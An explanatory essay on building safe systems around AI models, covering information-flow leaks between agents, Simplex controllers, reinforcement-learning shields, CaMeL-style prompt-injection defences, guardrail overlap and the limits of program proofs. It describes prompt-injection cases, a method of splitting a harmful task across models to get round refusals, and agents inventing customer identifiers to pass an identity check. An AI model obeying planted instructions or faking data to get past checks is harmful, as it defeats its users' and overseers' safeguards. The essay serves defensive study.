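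Control loops are also useful for thinking about loss of control. To keep an agent within limits, a developer has to observe what the agent does, understand it, decide on a response and carry it out. An agent that altered its own logs would interfere with the developer's ability to observe it, and one that copied itself to other people's computers would interfere with the developer's ability to carry out a response. Regulators need the same four abilities, and they can lose them through lobbying or a lack of staff. Loss of control might therefore happen gradually, as one loop after another weakens.

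Leveson argues that engineers can analyse sabotage in the same way as accidents, since a false process model is dangerous whatever made it false. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. But a capable agent with harmful aims might search for readings that make the software's process model false, so engineers would need more than a list of things that could go wrong by chance.

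### Two agents and a notebook

Safe parts can also form an unsafe system when nobody intends harm. Suppose a company runs two AI agents. The *reader* can open private customer records but cannot send anything outside the company. The *sender* can email outsiders but cannot open the records. Both agents track their work in a shared notebook.

The reader handles a complaint and writes in the notebook that a customer missed two deliveries because she was in hospital. Later, an employee asks the sender to update the delivery firm on missed deliveries. The sender finds the note and includes it in an email to the firm. Private information has left the company, although the reader sent nothing and the sender never opened a record.

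The company could have tested each agent on a million tasks without finding a violation, because neither agent breaks its rule. The trouble is that the rules are about what each agent does, while the company cares about where information goes. If an arrow means that information can pass from one place to another, the rules still allow this path:

> records → reader → notebook → sender → outsiders

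The rules removed the arrows from the records to the sender and from the reader to outsiders. But a leak is possible as long as any path leads from the records to outsiders, and one still runs through the notebook.

Testing combinations of agents soon becomes impractical, since ten agents form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. But a simple program can search even a large diagram for paths without any information about the models inside the agents. So the leak is easy to predict, even though it is emergent in Leveson's sense.

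Computer security researchers met this problem long before there were AI agents. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the US Air Force, described a rule under which a program that reads secret files may not write to less secret ones. This rule would have stopped the reader from using an ordinary notebook. In the 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that two systems could each satisfy a plausible definition of secrecy and still leak secrets when connected. He then proposed a stricter definition that, if each system met it, the connected systems would meet too. Whether safe parts make a safe whole can therefore depend on exactly what engineers require of the parts.

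In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt studied how an attacker can deliberately combine models to cause harm. The attacker gives the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a task to a strong model, which may refuse harmful requests, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model with little safety training, which may accept them. Together the models can produce a result that neither would have provided alone. The models in the study are now old, but the method doesn't depend on a fault in either model.

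Ordinary software may sometimes do something similar by accident, like the scaffold in Gringras's experiments that split tasks among separate workers.

The company with the notebook can at least redesign its own system. But when an attacker combines two firms' models, each firm sees only its own part of the work and only the attacker sees the whole, so in STAMP's terms the combination has no controller.

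### Promises that depend on other promises

Since around 1980, computer scientists have had a method, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*, for reasoning from safe parts to a safe whole. Engineers specify how each part will behave if its surroundings behave in a certain way. They then check that each part meets its specification and that something else in the system guarantees each of its assumptions.

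The company could use this method to repair its notebook. It could program the notebook to mark as private everything the reader writes after opening a record, and to show the sender only unmarked entries. The argument then goes as follows:

1. The reader can pass information to the sender only through the notebook.
2. The notebook never shows the sender an entry that might contain private data.
3. The sender has no other source of private data.
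4. So the sender has no private data to send.

This argument does not depend on how well either agent behaves, because steps 1 and 3 are about permissions and step 2 is about a short program that engineers can understand completely. The drawback is that the sender can no longer send harmless notes either, such as one saying that an order is late. The company might have to employ somebody to review entries and release the harmless ones, and the guarantee would then depend on that person's judgement.

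Sometimes two parts each rely on a guarantee from the other. Relying on both guarantees is sound, although it looks circular, if each part guarantees that it will behave correctly at the next step as long as the other has done so up to now. If both behave correctly at the start, both will do so at the next step, and at every step after that.

The same reasoning doesn't work for promises that something good will eventually happen. If two agents each promise only that they will reply once the other has written, both can keep their promises by staying silent forever.

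Engineers can rarely guarantee how a language model will behave, but they can also add up failure rates. Suppose a system has five parts, and each fails to meet its specification in at most one task in 1,000 when the parts it interacts with meet theirs. Then at most five tasks in 1,000 will involve a failure, even if the failures are related. This limit holds only if the individual rates are accurate, so they have to be measured on the kind of inputs each part will actually receive. An agent tested on clear requests from people may do worse when another agent writes its instructions.

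Conditional promises are also risky when nobody checks the conditions. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. It carried a navigation unit that had worked safely on Ariane 4, and Leveson stresses that the unit had not changed. Its software stored a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed in a space large enough for any Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory, and the value no longer fitted. The software's safety had depended on an assumption about the rocket, and nobody had checked that the assumption still held.

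### A motor without a car

The car industry uses a practical version of assume-guarantee reasoning. Its safety standard, ISO 26262, lets a supplier analyse a "safety element out of context", a part the supplier develops without knowing which car it will go into. The supplier states what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker has to check those assumptions.

McDermid and colleagues find this difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that carmakers could install in several ways, such as one for each wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. The same fault can have different effects in each layout. If a motor that drives the rear axle suddenly stops pulling, both rear wheels are affected, but if the motor drives only one wheel, the car may pull to one side. They found that analysing all the possible layouts was more complex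 than analysing one actual design.

A motor has only a handful of possible layouts, all of which involve turning wheels. A general-purpose language model may be used in a tutor, a pharmacy or a ship's planning software, and its developer cannot list all the possible uses, let alone analyse them. If engineers struggle to analyse the motor out of context, a general safety certificate for the model seems far from achievable.

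McDermid and colleagues want "upstream" testers, who work on models, to tell the "downstream" engineers who assess particular applications how a model tends to go wrong. One common problem is distributional shift, in which a model meets conditions unlike those in its training data. Engineers who know about this problem could ask whether a self-driving car would misread road signs after crossing from France into Germany, and whether this would put it on a dangerous path.

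McDermid and colleagues suggest adapting HAZOP, a method in which analysts use prompts such as "omission" and "too much" to consider possible deviations. HAZOP works for pipes and valves because engineers know what should flow through them. For a general-purpose model, analysts would first have to decide what counts as a deviation, which McDermid and colleagues regard as an open research problem.

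They also warn against directly comparing upstream numbers for models with downstream numbers for whole systems. Tests of models have found jailbreak success rates in the tens of percent, while engineers of dangerous machinery may aim for less than one unsafe failure in a million hours. How much this gap matters depends on what a successful jailbreak could do in a particular product. Even an AI's ability to gather resources and run more copies of itself could be used to attack computers, look for signs of cancer or produce pictures of cats.

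### Can anyone predict what emerges?

Leveson argues that people can analyse the safety of a large designed system, even if safety depends on interactions and the system has too many of them to examine. Unlike natural systems such as the weather, an aircraft has a design that people chose and can control changes to, so they can usually predict its emergent behaviour.

But earlier in the same paper she writes that engineers now build systems "for which we cannot anticipate or guard against unintended behavior". The two statements are in tension, though her method partly reconciles them. Analysts start from a hazard, such as private data reaching an outsider, and work backwards to find what could cause it, rather than trying to list everything a system might do. This makes the search much smaller, but they can still miss causes. The A320's designers knew that an airliner must be able to brake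 after landing, and they still missed the conditions in Warsaw.

Leveson's reply is less convincing for AI, because nobody designed the inside of a trained model the way people design an aircraft. Developers do design the permissions and connections around the model, so they can predict properties that depend only on those, such as whether any path leads from the records to outsiders. They are much less able to predict what a model will infer from the information it is allowed to see. After reading a thousand harmless notes about missed deliveries, the sender might correctly guess which customers are ill and mention it in an email.

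Even in one of Leveson's own examples, it is unclear how much engineers can achieve without understanding a component. Steam boilers often exploded in the nineteenth century, before anyone understood them well. *Engineering a Safer World* states that attempts to add safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside the boilers. But her 2020 paper credits relief valves and other devices with preventing or limiting some explosions before the science was complete. Both accounts could be partly right. An engineer can build a relief valve knowing only that too much pressure will burst a boiler, but the valve won't help if corrosion has weakened the metal so much that the boiler bursts at normal pressure.

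## Building a safe system around a model that carries no guarantee

After major surgery, a patient may have a pump that delivers morphine when she presses a button. She may press it far too often because she is confused or in great pain, and no engineer can verify her behaviour in advance. The pump has to be safe whatever she does, so it limits how much morphine it delivers in a given time. The limit works even if its designers know little about how she will behave.

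*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses the pump as an example of the general engineering problem of building a safe system around a component whose safety nobody can guarantee. A language model is such a component, so if engineers' solutions also work for language models, a company could support a claim that its system is safe without making any claim about the safety of the model itself.

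### A simple controller behind a complex one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published one solution, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. His student Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has proved that a slow sorting program is correct. She also has a much faster one that is too complicated to verify. She can use the fast program safely like this:

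1. The fast program runs in its own compartment, where it can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or change any.
2. A short verified program goes through the result once to check that the items are in order.
3. If they are, and the result arrived before a time limit, the system uses it.
4. Otherwise, the slow program sorts the list.

The restriction on adding and deleting items matters because an empty list would pass the check for order. With that restriction, the final list is correct whatever the fast program does. The method saves time because checking is much easier than sorting. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need nearly 500,000.

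Machines such as aircraft are harder to control this way, because often no program can tell whether a command is the right one. Simplex instead makes an easier check: whether the simple controller could still keep the machine stable after the command. It rejects any command that might make this impossible and allows the rest. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a simpler one based on the Boeing 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the simpler one can handle.

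Engineers have to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and that the simple one will still work in time when those faults occur. A coding agent that could edit the program checking its actions would violate this requirement, because one mistake could disable the check.

Simplex also needs a simple controller that can do the essential job. No short verified program can write software or answer a customer's complaint, so an AI agent's fallback is usually to stop and call a person. Stopping is acceptable for the pharmacy's ordering tool if a late order is only a nuisance, but it would not be safe for an aircraft in flight.

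### Shields that plan ahead

To use Simplex, engineers must know which actions leave a way back to safety. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) how a computer can work this out for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. They call the resulting safeguard a shield.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The agent is learning to run the tank with as little energy as possible, and engineers build its shield as follows:

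1. They write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or eventually happen.
2. They write a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the tank can behave.
3. A program combines the two into a game. The agent chooses the valve settings, and the environment chooses the flows, as unhelpfully as the world model allows.
4. The program finds every position from which the agent can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does.
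5. When the agent is running, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of those positions.

The resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because a check that waited until the tank was almost full would act too late. Opening the valve could add six litres in three seconds, which would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99 but fill a tank at 94 to its limit.

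A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace any unsafe choice. Developers can add the second kind later, because it works even with an agent that is already trained and has no information about the shield. They must leave it on, however, because an agent trained behind such a shield may never learn to avoid the unsafe actions that the shield always corrects, leaving an unsafe model inside a safe system.

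Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields enforce the rules and block no more than necessary, as long as the real environment behaves as the world model allows. If somebody installed a wider pipe that let in three litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could make the tank overflow. The designers of a shield can know very little about the agent, but they need to describe what its environment can do, which takes a few lines for a water tank and is much harder for the internet.

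### Keeping instructions apart from data

Security engineers have a similar problem with prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that an AI will read, and the AI may obey them as if they came from its user, because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. Training can make this rarer, but the programmer Simon Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that still work.

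In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a system called CaMeL, which limits the damage when a model does fall for such a trick. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it using a request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. An ordinary agent would read the notes, along with any instructions hidden in them, before deciding what to do next. CaMeL works differently:

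1. A *privileged* language model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, finds the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program without showing the results to the privileged model.
3. A *quarantined* language model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, so it cannot carry out any instructions hidden there.
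4. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the call and the tags and allows or refuses it. Policies are short, ordinary programs.

Willison had proposed using two models in this way in 2023, but without the tags and policies. In that version, attackers could not change the plan but could change the data it used. If an attacker replaced Bob's address in the notes with his own, the system would follow the unchanged plan and send the document to the attacker. A CaMeL policy can prevent this by requiring the system to ask the user before sending a document to any address the user doesn't already trust.

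### The cost in completed tasks

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging, with attacks hidden in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of the tasks. In later tests, it was also very secure but completed far fewer tasks.

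*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) compared CaMeL with their own extension of it. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off, and tested their own agent, Randori. The table shows how many tasks the systems completed when nobody was attacking them.

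| Test | CaMeL with policies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 30% | SecureClaw: 61% |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | CaMeLoT: 53% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | CaMeL without policies: 67%; Randori: 75% |

All three teams compared CaMeL with their own designs, and they used different set-ups. *ToolFence* (2026), which presents another competing design, also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

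The security rules directly cause some of the lost tasks. For example, in one banking task the agent has to pay the bill described in a file. A policy against making payments based on untrusted files has to block this, and a cautious bank might want it to. In real use, CaMeL could ask the user to approve the payment, but Willison warns that people who get too many such requests start approving everything.

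Somebody also has to write the policies. In *Soteria* (2026), which also enforces formal rules on agents, this took a few hours for each of three benchmarks. Two of them covered airline bookings and shop orders. Most of the time went on reading the written policies and checking the generated rules. Writing policies for a personal assistant that does whatever its owner asks would probably take much longer.

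Planning without seeing the data lowers task completion less for better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of agents on industrial tasks with CaMeL's policies turned off. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Its planner has to write its loops and branches before it sees anything.

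### Where the guarantee stops

CaMeL's guarantee depends on its interpreter keeping track of every tag, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it did not. In one, inserting untrusted text into a longer string made the text count as trusted. In another, a program sets a public flag to "rich" and clears it unless the account balance is high. If the balance is high, nothing changes the flag, so the interpreter never marks it as secret, even though it now reveals that the balance is high. A well-behaved planner would rarely write such a program, but the guarantee is supposed to cover every program.

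The interpreter that runs Randori has computer-checked proofs that rule out mistakes of this kind, though a proof about software doesn't cover everything that can happen on a running machine. In tests with three models, Randori resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It can also complete tasks that CaMeL's policies block, partly because its planner can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted in advance. Both successful attacks exploited this. The user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had changed the file. Tracing a payment request to the file doesn't show whether the request is genuine.

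CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together, as Peters-Gill and colleagues showed with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, but the applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to somebody else. The agent that read the database correctly treated its contents as untrusted. But the coordinating agent copied the summary into its instructions to a third agent, whose planner treated everything in them as trusted and sent the email. In assume-guarantee terms, CaMeL assumes that its user's instructions are trustworthy, and nothing guaranteed this when the "user" was another agent.

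The team's solution was to pass outside data between agents through a separate channel that planners cannot read. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never with the separate channel. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so a well-trained model can do as well as a guaranteed design on this benchmark. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and when people adapted their attacks to the models in a large trial, every leading model failed at least some of the time.

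A policy that examines one tool call at a time can also miss mistakes in the order of calls. CaMeLoT therefore checks the whole plan before running any of it. For example, a company might require its security agent to get approval before disconnecting a computer, and to eventually resolve or hand off every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans that each broke a rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The test favored CaMeLoT, because they deliberately chose rules that CaMeL cannot easily express.

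These defences protect against outsiders more than against the planner's own mistakes. CaMeLoT, for instance, treats any value the planner writes into its program as trusted. If the planner made up an account number, a check of the number's source would approve it.

### Blocking actions and finishing tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026) tested two fairly small open models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, with a checker that blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. Much of the trouble came from the agents inventing customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. After the checker blocked an action, they recovered at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the complicated shop tasks.

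In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call Sah's finding the most consequential in their survey of 38 studies published since 2022, but they rate its certainty as "very low" because it comes from a single study on one benchmark. Eight of the surveyed studies concern how to write specifications for agents, 15 how to check plans or behaviour against them, and ten how to enforce them. Six provide background, and one study falls into two groups.

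A system with a low rate of safe completion isn't necessarily dangerous, since a blocked agent that gives up may do no harm. The tasks that Sah's agents finished by inventing an identity are more worrying, because the checker allowed them. Dantas and colleagues suggest comparing identifiers with real records, which none of the systems they surveyed did.

An agent may also do better if the checker does more than refuse. The survey describes Agent-C, which steers a model towards a permitted action while it is still writing the tool call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. GPT-5 is much stronger than the models Sah tested, so comparing these results with Sah's cannot show how much of the difference is due to Agent-C's method.

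Any checker also needs the right specification. In one test covered by the survey, GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may do better, but a program that perfectly enforces a mistranslated rule can still allow the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

### Two filters with the same blind spot

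Many companies settle for something less rigorous and run several guardrails one after another. Suppose that two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the requests, or one in 10,000. But if the second filter misses exactly the same requests as the first, together they still miss one in 100. In general:

> P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

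Even a partial overlap in what two filters miss makes a large difference. Suppose that both filters miss the 0.5% of harmful requests written in a language neither can process, and that each misses another 0.5% independently of the other. Together they miss about 0.5%, which is 50 times the 0.01% they would miss if all their mistakes were independent. Adding a third filter with the same gap would hardly help.

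McDermid and colleagues suggest that two ideas from older safety engineering could help people judge AI guardrails. In a *common-mode failure*, several parts fail in the same way at the same time, perhaps because they use the same software design. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event, such as a flood, disables several parts at about the same time. Two AI filters might share a blind spot if their developers started from the same model or used the same examples of attacks. The standard guardrails that Choi and Kwon tested shared a blind spot because none of them checked anything beyond the proposed action.

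The overlap matters more when attackers can keep trying. Somebody who tries 100 unrelated attacks has about a 1% chance of at least one success if the filters together miss 0.01% of attacks, and about a 63% chance if they miss 1%.

Developers can estimate how much two filters' failures overlap by collecting attacks that get past one and counting how many also get past the other. They can also combine safeguards that work in different ways, as Boeing did with the 777's two controllers. A request in an unfamiliar language may get past a trained filter, but ten lines of code that cap payments will still block any payment over the limit.

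### Harm without a forbidden action

Simplex, shields and CaMeL all need a rule that a program can check and an action that it can block, but bad advice often involves neither. Suppose a web page falsely states that a drug is safe during pregnancy, and an assistant protected by CaMeL summarises the page for a pregnant patient. CaMeL permits every step, and the harm occurs when she believes the summary and takes the drug. Persuasion also involves only permitted steps, because the assistant is meant to give the user text to read.

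Checking advice is also much harder than checking a sorted list. To judge whether medical advice is right for a particular patient, a checker needs almost as much knowledge as the adviser, so in practice it would be another language model without a guarantee. Designers can instead restrict a system to a list of approved answers, as in Snover's hot-dog app. This would work well for questions about pharmacy hours, but it would rule out most of what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

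## What a proof of safety proves

The shield for the hot-water tank comes with a proof that the tank will never overflow, and the agent Randori runs on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs. Nobody has found a mistake in these proofs. But a wider pipe could still flood the room, and two attacks on Randori succeeded even though all its theorems still held. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about how much people can learn about a working machine from a proof about its program.

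### Proofs that nobody reads

The argument began with program verification, the formal proof that a program meets its specification. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argued that it was bound to fail. It pointed out that mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Confidence grows as colleagues read a proof, put it in their own words, generalise it and use it, but nobody wants to read the proof of a payroll program. De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code into an automatic verifier and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". They doubted that this would ever happen with a real program, and thought the programmer would have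 little reason to believe the message if it did.

They were wrong about this, mostly because computers took over checking the proofs. A proof checker compares every step of a proof with the rules of logic, and its core can be short enough for people to examine closely. People then have to trust only the core, not the 20,000 lines. Leslie Lamport, who replied to the paper in a 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, has since written that it made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions.

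De Millo and colleagues observed that customers' needs are informal and specifications are formal, so somebody has to translate the needs into a specification without a proof that the translation is right. They also observed that a proof may not carry over to a program that differs by a single line. Both observations still hold. They also worried that designers who trust a proof will leave out other protection. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected verified programs not to have any.

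### A moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Officers doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

Brian Cantwell Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argues that proving the system's program correct would not have prevented the false alarm. The designers had worked from a simplified description of the world that left out radar echoes from the moon. They would have based both the specification and the program on that description, so a proof would have shown that the two agreed with each other without checking either against the world. He therefore wants computer scientists to say that such proofs show "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". Simulations have the same weakness,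 because people build them from the same description.

Specifications are hard to write even when the outside world plays no part. Smith's example is a program that splits a number *C* into factors:

1. The first specification asks for numbers *A* and *B* such that *A* × *B* = *C*. Given 14, a program can answer 1 and 14, which is correct and useless.
2. The programmer adds that neither *A* nor *B* may be 1. The program can now answer −1 and −14.

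She could also require that both numbers be greater than 1. But then no program could meet the specification when *C* is 13, so she would have to decide what the program should do when *C* is prime. Each program could have a valid proof.

Leveson similarly writes, in a passage quoted by the blogger egdaylight, that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". The Mars Polar Lander and Warsaw Airbus accidents both fit this description.

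### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer went further. In the abstract of *Program verification* (1988), he writes that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing how programs perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee, by mathematical proof, how a program will perform.
2. Mathematical proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
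3. A program running on a computer is a physical process, and people can learn about physical processes only through experience, which never gives certainty.
4. So no proof can guarantee how a running program will perform.
5. So people have little to gain from seeking such guarantees and much to lose by relying on them.

In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise reports that Fetzer accepted a shorter summary along these lines, provided that the first premise described what supporters of verification believed.

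Ten researchers, including Leveson, denied believing it. In their letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), they accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since many technical papers had carefully set out the limits of proofs. Fetzer replied that he was attacking the views of Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. The University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* quotes Hoare calling programming "an exact science" and, elsewhere, expecting confidence in a fully proved system to be limited "only by the reliability of the electronics". John McCarthy, in *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people debug programs.

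Some prominent people held something like the view that Fetzer attacked, though many who worked on proofs did not. In the online quarrel *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position* (1990), one of Fetzer's critics quoted a 1985 warning by Donald Good, who built verification tools, that a proved program could still misbehave because of a bad specification, an unproved assumption, or a fault in the tools or hardware. The same critic granted that Hoare had said proved programs no longer need tests, but called the claim folly. Russell came close to Hoare's position in 2024 when he said that AI which is safe by construction would need no testing. Fetzer's argument works well against that claim.

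Other critics disputed how much the gap between mathematics and machines matters. William Bevier and two colleagues replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like the mathematical function it stands for that the difference hardly matters. They added that if mathematics could not describe anything physical, physics would be impossible too. Barwise agrees that verification is a branch of applied mathematics. A theorem about an equation helps astronomers predict an orbit if the equation fits the planet well enough. Computers fit their mathematical descriptions better than most things do, because people build them to match. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) thinks that Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who wants to abandon testing completely.

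Peter Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a short refutation of the claim that real programs cannot be verified. If a specification allows every possible behaviour, then any real program, running on any real machine, provably meets it. This shows that verifying a real program is possible, but also that a proof can be worth little when the specification rules nothing out.

Fetzer's fourth step is true if "guarantee" means certainty. The fifth doesn't follow, because engineers still do the calculations for a bridge even though nobody is certain that it will stand. A proof provides a conditional claim, which the computer scientist J Strother Moore stated as "if the gates behave as formally modeled, then the system behaves as specified".

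### From a theorem to a safe system

Moore's "if" covers only the hardware, and a claim that a deployed system is safe depends on more than that. Suppose that engineers have proved a theorem *T* about the pharmacy's ordering tool: its dose check never approves an order above 500 milligrams. To conclude that the deployed tool is safe from overdoses, they need six further premises:

1. The specification is right, so any order the check approves is safe. This is false if the patient is a small child.
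2. The mathematical description of the program matches the actual program. A whole number in mathematics can be as large as you like, but a number in a computer has to fit the space set aside for it, as the engineers of Ariane 5 discovered.
3. The tools are sound. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs, and the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the processor, doesn't change what it does.
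4. The hardware carries out those instructions correctly.
5. The environment is as the proof assumes. Orders arrive in milligrams, for example, and none can reach the dispatch queue without going through the check.
6. The version that the pharmacy runs, with its settings, is the one that the engineers proved.

Call the probability that premise *i* is false *q*ᵢ. Whether or not the premises are independent:

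> 1 − (*q*₁ + … + *q*₆) ≤ P(all six are true) ≤ 1 − (the largest *q*ᵢ)

If the specification has a 10% chance of being wrong and each of the other five premises has a 0.1% chance, the probability that all six are true is between 89.5% and 90%. A perfect proof checker would barely change this, but spending an hour checking the specification with a pediatrician might change it a lot. If a premise is false, the tool may still be safe, but the theorem is no longer a good reason to think so.

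The list also shows why "proved safe" is a system-level claim. The theorem is about a program, but the specification, the environment and the installed version all depend on where the program is used. If another pharmacy measures doses in micrograms, it can install the same software with the same proof and still have no protection from overdoses.

### An operating-system kernel

The best-known large proof about real software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the computer's memory and which resources each program may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a computer-checked proof, about 200,000 lines long, that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what their specification requires. Later proofs showed that a kernel meeting this specification stops programs from reading or changing data they have no permission to use. De Millo and colleagues had thought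 that nobody would ever verify a system large and flexible enough for real work.

These later proofs make seL4's specification unusually strong, but they are about keeping programs apart, not about what each program does with its own permissions. A pharmacy tool running on seL4 could still order ten times the intended dose. Klein also told Paulson that there are still things to test in the verified code, such as whether its interface is the one people intended.

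The description of the program covers the C code, but the original proof assumed that some low-level code was correct, including the code that starts the kernel. Code assumed to be correct is the first item on Klein's list of things that still need testing.

In 2009 people also had to trust the compiler. Researchers later removed that need for some processors by comparing the compiled instructions directly with the C code. The proof checker could also have bugs, but experience with it and similar tools is encouraging. Paulson mentions a study of C compilers that found bugs in CompCert, a verified compiler, but only in its unverified parts.

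Hardware has caused more trouble. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read memory belonging to the kernel. A kernel with no mistakes in its code could still be vulnerable, because its designers had relied on the processor to keep that memory private. Versions of seL4 for the affected processors needed a workaround, as other kernels did.

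Some devices in the kernel's environment, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the kernel. The proofs assume that somebody has restricted these devices or made sure they work correctly.

The last premise is the easiest to overlook. People can configure seL4 in many ways for different processors, and the proofs cover only some of these configurations. A customer who turns on an unverified option is running a version of seL4 to which the proofs don't apply.

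Klein and colleagues published their assumptions, so none of this is a criticism of them. Their proofs rule out many kinds of error, and engineers can use the proofs to see where to look for the rest. Shortening the result to "seL4 is proved secure" is misleading because it leaves out the assumptions.

### Sixteen bugs in verified software

These premises can fail in practice. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three formally verified distributed systems built by research groups. In a distributed system, several computers work together over a network. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to users.

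None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, although such bugs are common even in mature systems without proofs. The bugs were in what the proofs had taken for granted:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

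In Chapar, for example, users could end up with inconsistent data if the network delivered the same message twice. Networks sometimes do this, but the verified part relied on no message arriving twice.

These were research prototypes, so the number of bugs may not be typical of commercial products, but their location is more informative. The proofs held for the code they covered, and the bugs clustered at the boundary between verified and unverified code. Fonseca's team then built a testing tool aimed at this boundary that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Proof can therefore make testing more efficient by letting testers concentrate on a small part of the system.

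This boundary is large in an AI agent. CaMeL's interpreter, for instance, connects to language models, email accounts, files and web pages, any of which may behave in ways its designers didn't expect.

### What no checker can do

Some researchers think proofs of AI safety face a deeper obstacle. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. If such a predictor existed, somebody could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.

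In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack. As a safety example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever empty a bank account.

1. Take any program *P* that cannot touch the account, and add a line at the end that empties it.
2. The new program empties the account only if *P* stops.
3. So the checker's answer about the new program also settles whether *P* stops.
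4. But no program can settle this for every *P*, so the checker cannot exist.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They argued that a superintelligent machine would be general enough to run any program, so ensuring that it never does harm would mean solving Rice's problem for every program.

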